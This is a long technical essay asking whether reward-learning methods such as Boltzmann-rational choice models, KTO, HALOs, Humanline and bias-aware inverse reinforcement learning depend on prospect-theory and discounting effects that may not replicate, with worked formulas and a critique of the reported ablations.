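# Do bias-aware reward models rest on behavioral-economics effects that failed to replicate?

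## What a reward model assumes about the people it learns from

Preference learning means inferring what people value from their choices, ratings or behavior. It usually produces a reward model, a function (now almost always a neural network) that gives each outcome a score meant to track how much people value it. In the best-known use, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers ask people to compare an AI system's outputs, fit a reward model to the answers, and then train the system to produce outputs that score well.

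Because nobody can observe values directly, every method of this kind needs a rule that links what people value to what they choose. Under the standard rule, people choose what they value more, apart from random slips. Bias-aware methods also assume, or try to estimate, a systematic departure from rational choice, such as a tendency to weigh losses more heavily than gains or to favor immediate rewards. The formulas for these biases come from psychology and behavioral economics, where many well-known findings have shrunk or vanished when other researchers repeated the experiments. A method that corrects for a bias people don't have will misjudge what they value, and the error will carry over to any system developers train on the result.

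### From choices to rewards

For two options A and B the standard rule is

P(A preferred to B) = logistic(β(r(A) − r(B)))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the rewards, meaning how much the person values each option, and logistic(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a probability. This is the Boltzmann-rational model, and β is its rationality parameter. At β = 0 the person picks each option half the time, and as β grows the probability of picking the better option approaches 1. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, derived the model as the most random pattern of choice for someone who settles for options close to the best. β is lower when the person will settle for options further from the best.

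Suppose r(A) = 2 and r(B) = 1. The person picks A 73% of the time if β = 1, 95% if β = 3, and 55% if β = 0.2. Learning reverses this calculation. If 73 people in 100 pick A and the method assumes β = 1, it infers a reward gap of ln(73/27), or about 1. If it assumes β = 2, the same answers imply a gap of 0.5. Comparisons alone therefore determine only the product of β and the gap, and many implementations set β to 1. Adding 10 to both rewards changes nothing because, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) notes, only the gap matters.

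Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, did this with a neural network. They showed people pairs of one- or two-second clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game and asked which was better. The network predicted a reward for each moment, the method added up the rewards over each clip, and training adjusted the network until its predicted choices matched the real ones. They compared the result to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' points predicts who will win. Even this plain method includes some assumptions about psychology. Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that a person answers at random, because raters still make mistakes when one clip is far better. They also left out discounting, noting in a footnote that this could amount to modeling people as indifferent to when in the clip things happen.

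With β = 1, the rule is the Bradley-Terry model of 1952, which economists know as a binary logit. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) calls it the canonical basis for a reward model, and it was still the standard design in 2026. Few people take it literally, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends reading it as a local approximation to a complex feedback process. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), pooling comparisons from many raters yields a single score that depends on how the developers sampled and combined them, and there is no neutral "human preference" behind it.

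Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) applies the idea to behavior instead of answers. Someone drives a car or steers a robot arm, and the method looks for a reward function under which that behavior makes sense. Jeon and colleagues showed that one formula covers both comparisons and demonstrations. The probability that a person picks option c is exp(β·r(c)), divided by the sum of the same expression over every option in the set. For a comparison, the set has two members, and the formula reduces to the one above. For a demonstration, the set contains every path the person could have taken. In their example, a path has to cross a room with a rug in it. A single route around the rug to the goal rules out more candidate reward functions than a single comparison does, because the person passed over so many alternatives, but the method has to guess what those alternatives were. IRL also has a problem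 of identifiability. Even unlimited data of a given kind may not single out the true reward function, because sometimes several fit equally well. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) assume the true reward function can be identified so that they can study misspecification, a mismatch between the model of human choice that a method assumes and how people actually choose.

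### Why a bias does not average out

Random error does little lasting harm. If raters sometimes press the wrong button, they do so in both directions, so the better option still wins more than half the time, and enough answers will rank the options correctly. More answers don't correct a systematic bias, because it pushes every answer the same way.

Suppose a change brings a gain of 5 and a loss of 3, while leaving things as they are is worth 0. The change is worth 2, so a person with β = 1 who makes only random errors picks it 88% of the time. If the person instead counts every loss at 2.25 times its size, the change feels like 5 − 6.75 = −1.75, and they pick it 15% of the time. A method that assumes the Boltzmann-rational model will then estimate the change's value as −1.75, and a thousand more answers will only make that wrong estimate more precise. Adjusting β doesn't help, because a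 positive β can change the size of the gap between two rewards but not its sign.

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015) warns that if a bias keeps someone from choosing a preferred option, a method that treats these failures as noise may conclude that the person never preferred it. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) make the same criticism of RLHF in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, arguing that using a fixed β amounts to assuming that departures from people's true rewards are uniform noise.

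One common fix keeps the logistic rule but replaces the reward inside it with a distorted version, and the modeler must specify the distortion. The simulated people in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022), for example, choose with Boltzmann-style randomness over a value function already distorted by some bias.

### The formulas

Prospect theory is Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's account of how people choose between gambles. Its value function measures an outcome x from a reference point, often the status quo:

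v(x) = x^α for gains (x ≥ 0)

v(x) = −λ(−x)^α for losses (x < 0)

An α below 1 makes each further dollar count for less. The loss-aversion coefficient λ measures how much more a loss weighs than a gain of the same size. Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, reported median values of α = 0.88 and λ = 2.25. With those values, a gain of $100 has a value of about 58, and a loss of $100 has a value of about −129. The median participant wanted a chance to win $202 before accepting a coin flip that might cost them $100. The ratio of the required gain to the possible loss fell from 2.44 when the possible loss was $25 to 1.87 when it was $150. The participants were 25 graduate students at Berkeley and Stanford, who each received a flat $25 for three one-hour sessions.

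The theory's other half is probability weighting: people act as if small probabilities were larger than they are and large ones smaller. Tversky and Kahneman used

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

with a median γ of 0.61 for gains and, in the matching formula for losses, 0.69. For a gamble with a single prize, w(p) replaces the probability of winning. With γ = 0.61, a 5% chance counts as roughly 13% and a 95% chance as roughly 79%. The two described the fit as reasonably good for probabilities between 0.05 and 0.95, a range that leaves out the very rare outcomes for which people most often invoke the idea.

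Under hyperbolic discounting, a person values a reward of size A at delay t at A/(1 + kt), where k measures impatience. The rational benchmark is exponential discounting, A·e^(−kt), which reduces the value by the same percentage for every extra month. Hyperbolic discounting can make people reverse their plans. Suppose k is 2 per year and a person can have $50 today or $100 in a year. The person values these at $50 and about $33, so they take the $50. If both dates are five years later, the values are about $4.50 and $7.70, so the person plans to wait for the $100, but five years later they take the $50 after all. Exponential discounting with a single k rules out such reversals because the ratio of the two values depends only on the one-year gap between them. *Basic Behavioral Processes Involved in Procrastination* points out that exponential discounting can also produce reversals if the smaller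 reward has a higher k than the larger one, but this requires a second parameter. Present bias, a closely related model, keeps exponential discounting but multiplies the value of everything later than now by one factor below 1, the present-bias parameter.

Anchoring is the pull of a previously considered number on a later judgment. Tversky and Kahneman included it among the heuristics in *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974). In their demonstration they spun a wheel of fortune, asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number it showed, and then asked for an estimate. *Are quality assessments in science affected by anchoring effects?* repeats the result: people who started from 10 gave a median estimate of 25, and people who started from 65 gave 45. A simple formula for this is a weighted average,

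estimate = a × anchor + (1 − a) × unanchored estimate

where a is the anchor's weight. If both groups would have given the same answer without an anchor, a is the difference between their estimates divided by the difference between the anchors, here 20/55 or 0.36. Psychologists call that ratio the anchoring index. Wu, Farmer and colleagues (2026), in *The Robustness of Anchoring in a Naturalistic VR‐Based Task*, fitted the weighted average to people's guesses about the height of a virtual platform they stood on, and found a weight of about 0.19. When they estimated the weight from the spread of the answers instead, they got 0.10.

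### What a method can do with a bias

The most obvious use of a bias model is to correct for the bias. This assumes that people have settled preferences which the bias obscures. Horter and colleagues make a modest correction by lowering β for comparisons in which a language model detects a likely bias, so that those answers count for less. A fuller correction puts one of the formulas above into the choice rule and solves for the underlying reward. Either correction has to match a distortion that is actually in the data.

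A method might instead reproduce the bias, on the view that it is part of what people value. Someone who dreads losing the use of a hand more than they would enjoy gaining an equal ability is not obviously making a mistake. In *It will be worth it, in the end*, Newall and Peacey (2026) distinguish preferences from failings in choices about time. On their account, a person who prefers to have things sooner, consistently and at every date, just has a high discount rate, and a choice is a failing only if the person later regrets it. A replication cannot settle whether a given choice is a preference or a failing, because the experiment records only what the person chose.

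The loosest way to use a bias is to borrow its mathematical shape for a training loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) does this with prospect theory's value function, replacing its power curve with a logistic one and dropping probability weighting. Such a loss can train good models even if the psychology is wrong, but the psychology is then no longer a reason to expect good models.

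### What "failed to replicate" can mean

Evidence about these biases comes mostly from direct replications and meta-analyses. A direct replication repeats an earlier study's procedure with new people to see whether the result recurs, while a meta-analysis statistically summarizes many studies of one effect. Many Labs 1, a project that reran older psychology experiments, repeated an anchoring task in which people estimate such things as the number of babies born each day in the United States after seeing a figure that is far too high or far too low. *Ok Google*, a paper on collecting data through voice assistants, reports that the effect recurred.

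Journals publish striking results more readily than dull ones, and this publication bias can make effects look larger in meta-analyses than they are. Suppose an effect is truly 0.2 on some scale, each study measures it with a standard error of 0.2, and journals print only significant positive results. About one study in six is published, and the average estimate in those studies is 0.5. A meta-analysis of them would also give about 0.5, with a narrow confidence interval, unless it corrected for the missing studies. A large replication published regardless of its result would give something near 0.2, and journalists might well call that a failure even though the effect is real.

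Each bias raises four separate questions: whether the effect exists, how large it is, what mathematical form it takes, and whether it carries over to the setting where a method uses it. People say an effect "failed to replicate" when the answer to any of these is unfavorable, but the damage to a method depends on which one it is.

Correcting for an effect that does not exist introduces an error. If the effect exists but is smaller than the method assumes, the method overcorrects, which can matter just as much. In the earlier example, a person picks a change with a loss of 3 only 15% of the time, which implies a felt value of −1.75. If the method knows the loss but not the gain, then with λ = 2.25 it infers a gain of 5 and judges the change worthwhile by 2. But if the person's λ were really 1.3, the gain would be 2.15, and the change would leave them worse off by 0.85. The method would then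 recommend a change that the person was right to turn down, even though it correctly assumed that loss aversion exists.

It is hard to test which equation describes people's choices. Tversky and Kahneman warned that fitting a particular curve mixes up a test of the theory with a test of the curve, so they relied mostly on qualitative patterns. Different equations can also produce the same behavior. In Newall and Peacey's model, people who discount consistently, not hyperbolically, still reverse their plans because they don't picture the future beyond a limited horizon. If such a person neglects a pension, a method that assumes hyperbolic discounting will wrongly infer that they care little about it, when they never pictured it.

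An effect can pass every laboratory test and still be absent from the data a reward model learns from, and I think this question of transfer is the one most likely to get skipped. An RLHF rater compares two pieces of text, with no gamble and usually no money involved, and it isn't clear what would count as a loss. Lindner and El-Assady (2022), in *Humans are not Boltzmann Distributions*, argue that feedback varies with the person and the context and changes during the interaction, which would make any single borrowed constant suspect. Wu and colleagues cite some evidence that biases weaken or disappear in more natural tasks, though anchoring held up in theirs. In *Conducting Online Behavioral Research Using Crowdsourcing Services in Japan*, numbers taken from people's own phone numbers shifted students' estimates toward those numbers, but the researchers detected no such shift among crowd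 workers, the sort of people who often label data. Some 9% of the workers gave exactly the figure that an internet search returns, against 5% of the students, so looking up the answer may explain part of this result. The evidence that the groups differ is thin, however, because a significant result in one sample and a non-significant result in the other do not establish a difference, and the model that tested both groups together fitted poorly.

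## Language-model training losses built on prospect theory

Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) trains a language model on verdicts on single responses, such as a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, whereas RLHF usually needs comparisons between two responses. KTO has no separate reward model. Its loss uses the probabilities the language model gives to responses, and a response's reward is how much more likely training has made it. Ethayarajh and colleagues adapted the loss from prospect theory's value function, and in their tests KTO matched or beat the leading alternative. However, the version most people run disables loss aversion.

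### From a gamble to a training loss

A language model assigns a probability to every possible response y to a prompt x. Before training, developers freeze a copy of the model, the reference model. KTO defines the reward of a response as

r(x, y) = log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]

where π is the probability under the model in training and π_ref the probability under the frozen copy. A reward of 5 means that training has made the response e^5, or about 148, times as likely.

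This definition comes from RLHF. There, developers maximize a reward model's score minus a penalty for drifting from the reference model. For the model that does this best, the log-ratio equals the reward, up to a constant factor and a term that is the same for every response to a given prompt. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), the method that researchers most often compare with KTO, uses the same fact. It puts the log-ratios of a preferred and a rejected response into the Bradley-Terry rule:

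DPO loss = −log logistic(b(r(x, preferred) − r(x, rejected)))

The constant b, often 0.1, limits how far the model drifts.

KTO has no rejected response to compare with, so it needs another reference point. Ethayarajh and colleagues assumed that people judge a response against everything the model might have said, so they set the reference point z₀ to the average reward of the model's own responses. This average is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far the model has moved from its frozen copy. Because sampling enough responses to compute it would be slow, KTO pairs each prompt in a training batch with a response to a different prompt, averages the log-ratios, and replaces a negative average with zero. Ethayarajh and colleagues concede that this estimate is biased, but argue that a person's own reference point would also be biased, toward outputs they had recently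 rated.

The last step turns the distance from the reference point into a value. Tversky and Kahneman's power curve made training numerically unstable, so KTO replaces it with the logistic function:

value of a desirable response = λ_D · logistic(β(r − z₀))

value of an undesirable response = λ_U · logistic(β(z₀ − r))

The loss for each response is its weight, λ_D or λ_U, minus its value. The saturation parameter β sets how quickly the curve flattens. Suppose β = 0.1, z₀ = 1, both weights are 1, and a response has a reward of 5. The logistic function of 0.1 × (5 − 1), or 0.4, is about 0.60. If the rater liked the response, the loss is 0.40 and training makes the response more likely. If the rater disliked it, the loss is 0.60 and training makes it less likely.

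Like the original value function, the logistic curve is steepest at the reference point and flattens in both directions. When β(r − z₀) is 3 or −3, a response affects the model less than a fifth as much as it would at the reference point. Under KTO, a response therefore has little effect on training once its probability has risen or fallen far from where it started.

### What became of loss aversion

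Prospect theory's loss-aversion coefficient λ applies to outcomes below the reference point, but KTO's weights depend on whether the rater liked the response. A liked response has the weight λ_D whether its reward is above or below the reference point, so its curve has no kink there. Ethayarajh and colleagues reasoned that by the end of training every good response would be above the reference point and every bad one below it, so the two weights would then have the same effect as λ. They acknowledged that this need not be true earlier in training.

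Both weights are 1 by default, which removes loss aversion altogether. For uneven data, Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend choosing weights so that

1 ≤ λ_D n_D / (λ_U n_U) ≤ 3/2

where n_D and n_U are the numbers of desirable and undesirable examples. With 1,000 good responses and 10,000 bad ones, λ_U would be 1 and λ_D between 10 and 15. The rule thus gives good responses, as a group, at least as much weight as bad ones. Carrying over Tversky and Kahneman's λ of 2.25 would make the ratio 1/2.25, or 0.44. Ethayarajh and colleagues found the range by trial and error. A ratio of 4:3 worked best on data drawn from three collections of preferences, and 1:1 on a fourth, UltraFeedback. They suggest that extra weight on bad responses may still help where avoiding harm matters most, as in preventing toxic output.

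Explanations of KTO for practitioners still invoke loss aversion, although the default settings weight good and bad examples equally. Hugging Face's *KTO Trainer*, the documentation for KTO in the TRL training library, describes the method as weighting examples asymmetrically "to reflect human loss aversion". The same page lists a default of 1 for both weights, explains them as a correction for imbalanced data, and recommends a ratio between 1:1 and 4:3. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) says a thumbs-down should produce a stronger gradient than a thumbs-up, but it also lists both default weights as 1.0. The survey *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) likewise attributes an asymmetry in KTO's losses to loss aversion. Researchers who run KTO as a baseline tend to use equal weights, as in *GAW-PO* (2026), where splitting each preference pair produced as many good examples as bad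 ones. Whether loss aversion replicates therefore has little bearing on KTO as people run it.

Ethayarajh and colleagues support KTO with a theorem that also requires equal weights (λ_D = λ_U). Suppose a prompt has two possible responses, and a fraction p of raters, more than half, prefer A while the rest prefer B. DPO's best solution multiplies the reference model's odds of A over B by (p/(1 − p))^(1/b). If p = 0.6 and b = 1, the multiplier is 1.5, so if the reference model favors B three to one, the trained model still favors B two to one. If b = 0.1, the multiplier is about 58, and the trained model still favors B only if the reference model favors B by more than about 58 to one. With equal weights, a KTO update always raises the odds of A.

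The comparison slightly overstates KTO's advantage, because DPO also raises the odds of A here but stops too soon. KTO's guarantee also depends on the condition on the weights. With loss-averse weights of λ_U = 2.25 and λ_D = 1 in the same derivation, and the same 60–40 split, KTO's first update *lowers* the odds of A whenever the reference model favors B by more than about 3.2 to 1, which is when the majority most needs the guarantee.

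### Which ingredients the tests support

To find out which parts of the loss matter, Ethayarajh and colleagues changed them one at a time. They trained a version of the language model Mistral-7B on UltraFeedback and measured, among other things, its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, and on BIG-Bench Hard (BBH), a set of difficult reasoning tasks. In the runs that changed λ_D, they kept λ_U at 1.

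| Training loss | GSM8K | BBH |
|---|---|---|
| KTO, default (λ_D = 1) | 53.5 | 52.6 |
| λ_D = 0.5 (bad responses count double) | 47.0 | 30.5 |
| λ_D = 0.75 | 52.0 | 50.6 |
| λ_D = 1.33 | 52.0 | 45.4 |
| λ_D = 2 (good responses count double) | 43.0 | 45.3 |
| No reference point (z₀ = 0) | 49.5 | 49.0 |
| Concave everywhere | 42.5 | 43.2 |
| Risk-neutral (a straight line) | 42.0 | 6.1 |
| DPO | 40.0 | 44.1 |

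The setting closest to human loss aversion, λ_D = 0.5, lowered scores by 6.5 points on GSM8K and 22.1 on BBH. Doubling the weight on good responses also hurt performance, so these runs are better evidence for equal weighting than for the reverse of loss aversion. Even λ_D = 1.33, which is within the recommended range, lowered the BBH score by 7 points. HumanEval, a coding test, was an exception, with both doubled settings beating the default by a little over a point.

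Diminishing sensitivity, the flattening of the curve away from the reference point, looks more useful. The concave version flattens for gains but keeps getting steeper for losses, as DPO's curve does, and its scores fall to roughly DPO's level. KTO may work because people become less sensitive to further losses as losses grow, but Ethayarajh and colleagues also give an explanation based on labeling errors. If a response that a rater supposedly liked has a very low reward, the label may be wrong, and a flat curve keeps the model from trying to fit it. Someone designing a loss for noisy labels might choose such a curve without knowing about prospect theory.

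The risk-neutral version never flattens, so training keeps pushing good responses up and bad ones down with the same force, however far they have already moved. Its score of 6.1 on BBH seems more likely to result from unstable training than from a wrong assumption about people's attitude to risk, especially since the same model still beat DPO on GSM8K.

Removing the reference point lowered scores by only about 4 points on each test, and it isn't clear that a difference this small is real. Ethayarajh and colleagues report one score per setting, without error bars. Every GSM8K score in their comparison is a multiple of half a point, which is consistent with a 200-question test. With 200 questions, each score would have a standard error of about 3.5 points, and the difference between two scores would have a standard error of about 5, or somewhat less if the models tend to miss the same questions.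 The 11-point drop for the concave version would then be about two standard errors, and the drop from removing the reference point would be less than one. Variation between training runs would add to the uncertainty.

More fundamentally, these results cannot show that people value text according to the curve that produced the best scores. The ablations compare ways of training a model on UltraFeedback's ratings, which come from an AI system, and measure how accurately the trained model answers math and reasoning questions.

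Ethayarajh and colleagues did ask people to judge outputs in a different experiment. In 214 comparisons for each method, raters preferred the KTO model's answer to one from the dataset 72.9% of the time, and the DPO model's answer 62.1% of the time. This suggests that people like what KTO produces, but it doesn't show which part of the loss is responsible. The KTO paper calls a value function for money gambles "almost certainly different" from how people judge text.

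### Comparisons by other groups

KTO's advantage over DPO is less consistent in other researchers' tests. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, compared five training methods on material unlike the training data. In one task, a Llama model learned from preferences about summaries of Reddit posts and then summarized news articles. An AI judge compared its summaries with human-written ones. Across five combinations of training data, DPO had the higher win rate in three (58.1 to KTO's 41.0, 68.5 to 55.4, and 56.8 to 56.4) and KTO in two (51.1 to 38.3, and 83.0 to 78.5). The combination on which KTO scored 83.0 used examples written by a larger model, and plain fine-tuning on those examples, with no preference loss, scored 83.4.

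The training data often mattered more than the loss. In the same study's safety task, the KTO-trained Llama model scored 35.5 or 64.1 on unfamiliar kinds of harm, depending only on the examples used in an earlier stage of training.

Other comparisons support the same conclusion. *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization* (2026) trained models with KTO and DPO on the same pool of programs that had passed or failed their tests. The two methods' results differed by at most 0.012 on each of seven scores ranging from 0 to 1. In *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025), a new method with no psychological basis beat KTO on a dataset of conversations from Anthropic, although KTO had an additional setting to tune.

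Where KTO does perform better, the mechanics of training may explain why. *Enhancing Tool Learning in Large Language Models with Hierarchical Error Checklists* (2025) examines pairs in which the good and bad responses are nearly identical, such as two calls to a software tool that differ in one number. DPO did badly on these pairs. The paper attributes this to DPO's gradient, which depends on the difference between the two responses and so mostly cancels out when they share nearly all their text.

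The data format doesn't require prospect theory either. *Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback* (2026) describes Binary Classifier Optimization, which also learns from thumbs-up and thumbs-down verdicts. It treats the log-ratio reward as the output of an ordinary classifier trained to separate good responses from bad. The classifier's loss has the same shape as the concave version that did poorly in the KTO ablation. The paper presents this shape as an advantage because the model keeps learning from examples that KTO would largely ignore. Which loss is better probably depends on how many of those examples are mislabeled.

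The reference point has better support than the original ablation gave it. In *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization*, Jindal, Sang and colleagues (2025) adapted KTO to models that refine a whole text at once instead of writing it from left to right. They replaced the usual reference point with the average reward of the current training batch. This raised the model's win rate against its starting version by 5.3, 7.3 and 9.3 percentage points in three settings, compared with using no reference point. They argue on statistical grounds that centering the rewards makes training less noisy and keeps the rewards on the steep part of the curve. A batch average is also hard to interpret as something a rater has in mind.

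Jindal and colleagues also removed good or bad examples, adjusting the weights to compensate. Removing good examples hurt much more than removing bad ones. They compare this to the "gain sensitivity" in the KTO paper, but the result concerns how much a model learns from each kind of example, not how strongly a person feels about it.

### The claim that DPO and PPO already encode human biases

Besides introducing KTO, Ethayarajh and colleagues define a family of human-aware losses (HALOs) and prove that it includes both DPO and the clipped form of proximal policy optimization (PPO), the reinforcement learning algorithm traditionally used in RLHF. They suggest that these methods succeed partly because they reflect human biases.

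A loss qualifies as a HALO only if it applies a value function to the difference between a response's log-ratio reward and some reference point. The value function must never decrease, but it need not flatten or weigh losses more heavily than gains. The definition therefore doesn't require most of the features that make prospect theory a theory of bias.

DPO fits the prospect-theory form if the rejected response supplies the reference point and log logistic(z) is the value function. This curve looks loss-averse because a gain of 1 from zero adds 0.38 to the value, while a loss of 1 subtracts 0.62. But the formula comes from the Bradley-Terry model, where it is the log-probability that a rater with random error but no bias makes the choice in the data. It therefore can't be evidence that raters are loss-averse. DPO's curve is also more lopsided than KTO's default, which weights gains and losses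 equally.

The proof for PPO needs a more artificial construction. PPO divides a token's new probability by its old one (a token is a word or part of a word) and clips the ratio to a range such as 0.8 to 1.2, to limit how much a single update can change the model. To fit this into the definition, the proof takes the reference point from a mixture of the old and new models, in proportions chosen to make the reference point exactly zero. This satisfies the definition, but the proof doesn't depend on any rater having such a reference point.

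The experimental evidence for the family is also limited. Ethayarajh and colleagues compared two HALOs, DPO and a simplified PPO, with two methods outside the family, on models from 1.4 to 30 billion parameters. The HALOs did at least as well at every size, but the difference was significant only at 13 billion parameters and above. The four methods also differ in many other ways, and Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to say whether being a HALO itself helps.

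The idea has nevertheless spread beyond language models. *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (2025) starts from prospect theory's reference point, diminishing sensitivity and loss aversion, and uses the HALO form to derive a loss for continuous control problems, such as moving a robot safely.

### Humanline and probability weighting

KTO leaves out probability weighting because people never see a language model's full range of possible responses. *Humanline* (Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh, 2025) restores it to explain why models usually improve more when they learn online, from responses they have just generated, than offline, from a fixed collection that often comes from other models. Liu and colleagues propose that people judge a model by a distorted impression of what it tends to produce, in which extreme outputs get too much weight. Fresh samples from the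 model come closer to that impression than samples from a fixed collection. *Humanline* proves that if the distribution of training samples is close enough to the impression, the usefulness estimated from the samples will be close to the usefulness people perceive.

Liu and colleagues then connect this distortion to clipping. Any one response of ordinary length is extremely improbable, and for tiny probabilities Tversky and Kahneman's weighting formula is close to p^γ. A response's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so the distortion also splits into one factor per token. They show that randomly rejecting tokens can reproduce the distortion if the rejection threshold is drawn from a Beta distribution, which covers values between 0 and 1, with parameters γ and 1. They generalize the rule by letting both parameters vary and adding a second threshold, then take a limit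 in which the thresholds are no longer random. The resulting rule ignores any token whose probability ratio falls outside a fixed range, much like PPO's clipping.

The link to psychology gets weaker at each step. With Tversky and Kahneman's γ of 0.61, a response with a probability of 10^−50 gets a weight of about 10^−30.5, some 30 billion billion times its true probability. That probability is far below the range where they found the formula fits reasonably well. The limit also requires both parameters of the Beta distribution to grow without bound, while prospect theory's γ stays between 0 and 1. The ends of the clipping range can take almost any value, so γ doesn't predict them. In their experiments, Liu and colleagues let the ratio vary from 0.22 to 4.48 because that worked best for following instructions. They have shown that a generalized version of probability weighting can be made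 to yield clipping, but they haven't shown that clipping matches a distortion people have.

The humanline version of a method clips each token's ratio before it enters the loss. Every few steps, it also updates the reference model to a recent version of the model in training, which Liu and colleagues call syncing. They tested this on DPO, KTO and GRPO, a simpler relative of PPO that scores each response against others to the same prompt. Online training of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model gave win rates 1.3 to 1.6 times those of offline training. The humanline versions matched those win rates using only offline data, and humanline GRPO trained more than six times as fast as online GRPO. Data quality still mattered, because the model did worse when it trained on responses to which the reference model assigned especially low probability.

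Those are useful gains, but most of them came from syncing. Without it, performance was as bad as in ordinary offline training. Clipping closed the rest of the gap. Liu and colleagues justify syncing by arguing that the standard for judging a model should change as the model improves. This argument is about reference points and doesn't depend on the probability-weighting formula.

None of these experiments measured human perception. A reward model scored the responses for training, and GPT-4.1 judged the results. Liu and colleagues assume that the distortion has the same shape for model outputs as for money, and they list this assumption as a limitation. They consider it intractable to measure how people perceive probabilities over so many possible outputs. But researchers could test something narrower, such as whether people's estimates of how often a chatbot gives wrong answers match its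 actual error rate.

The mathematics results weaken the psychological explanation. Liu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO, using a program to check its format and final answers. When they collected new responses only once every 64 steps, ordinary GRPO became significantly worse, while humanline GRPO matched fully online training at 59.3% on the test. No person's impression of the model affects this reward, and whether an answer is correct doesn't depend on how anyone perceives its probability. Liu and colleagues suggest that perceptual biases may still help because the model reasons in language, which is a human abstraction, but they don't explain why a distortion in how people judge gambles should make a model better at mathematics. PPO's designers introduced clipping to stabilize training, a purpose that applies equally well whether a person or a program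 does the grading.

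## Inferring values from the choices of biased people

KTO needs only the shape of a bias. Other methods build the bias into a model of the person and infer the reward, or values, that would lead someone with that bias to act as this person did. These methods rely on published findings for the parts of the model that their designers copied from the literature rather than fitted to people's own choices. In the methods tested on people, researchers mostly copied the equations and fitted the numbers in them.

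### Donuts and detours

In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Owain Evans, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Noah Goodman used cartoon characters who walk around a small grid of streets looking for lunch. Alice takes the shortest route to a vegetarian café, but passes a donut store on the way and eats there instead. Her route is strange for a rational person, because another branch of the donut store was closer if she wanted donuts, and she should have kept walking if she wanted the café. Beth takes a longer route to the café that avoids the tempting donut store.

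Evans and colleagues explain both paths with hyperbolic discounting. A character at delay d from an outcome with utility U values an action at

U/(1 + kd) + the expected value of what follows, at delay d + 1

and chooses actions by the Boltzmann-rational rule, applied to these values. Each restaurant has an immediate utility and another that arrives one step later, so a meal can be tempting up close and worse overall. The characters also differ in how they predict their own behavior. A naive planner like Alice assumes that she will still want later what she wants now. A sophisticated planner like Beth knows that the donuts will be hard to resist when she is standing next to them, and plans around it.

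The method infers a person's impatience (k) together with their utilities, beliefs, level of random error and type (naive, sophisticated, or not discounting at all). It starts by treating all values within set limits as equally likely, then uses Bayes' rule to calculate how probable each combination is given the path. For Alice, the result is that either she acts very randomly or she is naive. If she is naive, the café must be worth more to her than the donuts, since she set out for it, but not so much more that she could have resisted them. If a noodle shop near the café is closed, another possible explanation for Beth's path is that she wanted noodles and didn't know about the closure.

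In a third example, a character eats donuts twice and goes to the café once. A method that doesn't model time inconsistency infers that the character prefers donuts and treats the café visit as an error. The full model gives a probability of 0.59 that the character prefers the café, because the one visit involved a detour like Beth's.

Evans and colleagues compared these inferences with people's. They showed 120 participants episodes suggesting that Alice or Beth liked the café, then showed them that character's path and asked how plausible various explanations were. Participants gave the highest ratings to giving in to temptation for Alice and to avoiding temptation for Beth. Another 71 participants, who did not see the earlier episodes, wrote their own explanations. They mentioned false beliefs and plain preferences more often than temptation. The model ranked the same three kinds of explanation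 highest. For the third example, 54% of 50 participants thought the character preferred the café.

That last result is weaker than it looks. It amounts to 27 people out of 50, and an even split is within the paper's own 7-point margin of error. If each person gave one answer, the 95% margin would be about 14 points.

The participants were guessing the preferences of a cartoon character who had no real ones, so their agreement with the method shows only that it matches ordinary intuitions about temptation. If those intuitions are mistaken, a method that matches them will be wrong too. Evans and colleagues list finding another standard of comparison as a priority for further work.

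### The gym membership

Planners whose preferences change over time can handle the change in more ways than the two above. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) defines three types of planner and illustrates them with a gym example. Buying a membership has a reward of −1, exercising −16, and enjoying the benefits 30. The person can go home at any point, which has a reward of 0 and ends the episode. The person multiplies a reward t steps away by d(t) = 1/(1 + t), which is hyperbolic discounting with k = 1.

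At the start, exercise is one step away and its benefits are two steps away, so the full plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, which is better than going home. Once the person has bought the membership, exercise is immediate and its benefits are one step away, so exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, which is worse than going home.

A *resolute* planner sticks to the original plan, buying the membership and exercising. A *naive* planner buys it, expecting to exercise, but then goes home. A *sophisticated* planner predicts this change of plan and goes home without buying. Exponential discounting rules out such changes, so all three planners behave identically under it. Skalse and Abate cite a proof that no other form of discounting rules out these changes.

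Now suppose that an analyst who assumes exponential discounting watches someone repeatedly buy a gym membership and go home. Going home seems to show that the person finds exercising not worth the effort, even counting the benefits. But then they can't have bought the membership to exercise, so buying it must have a reward of at least 0. The analyst wrongly concludes that this person likes paying for gym memberships and doesn't want to get fit.

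An analyst who knows that the membership costs 1 can't draw the first conclusion and has to attribute the choice to random error. If the person does this once and the analyst assumes β = 1, the best-fitting explanation is that the person was virtually certain not to exercise and bought the membership by mistake, which has a probability of 27%.

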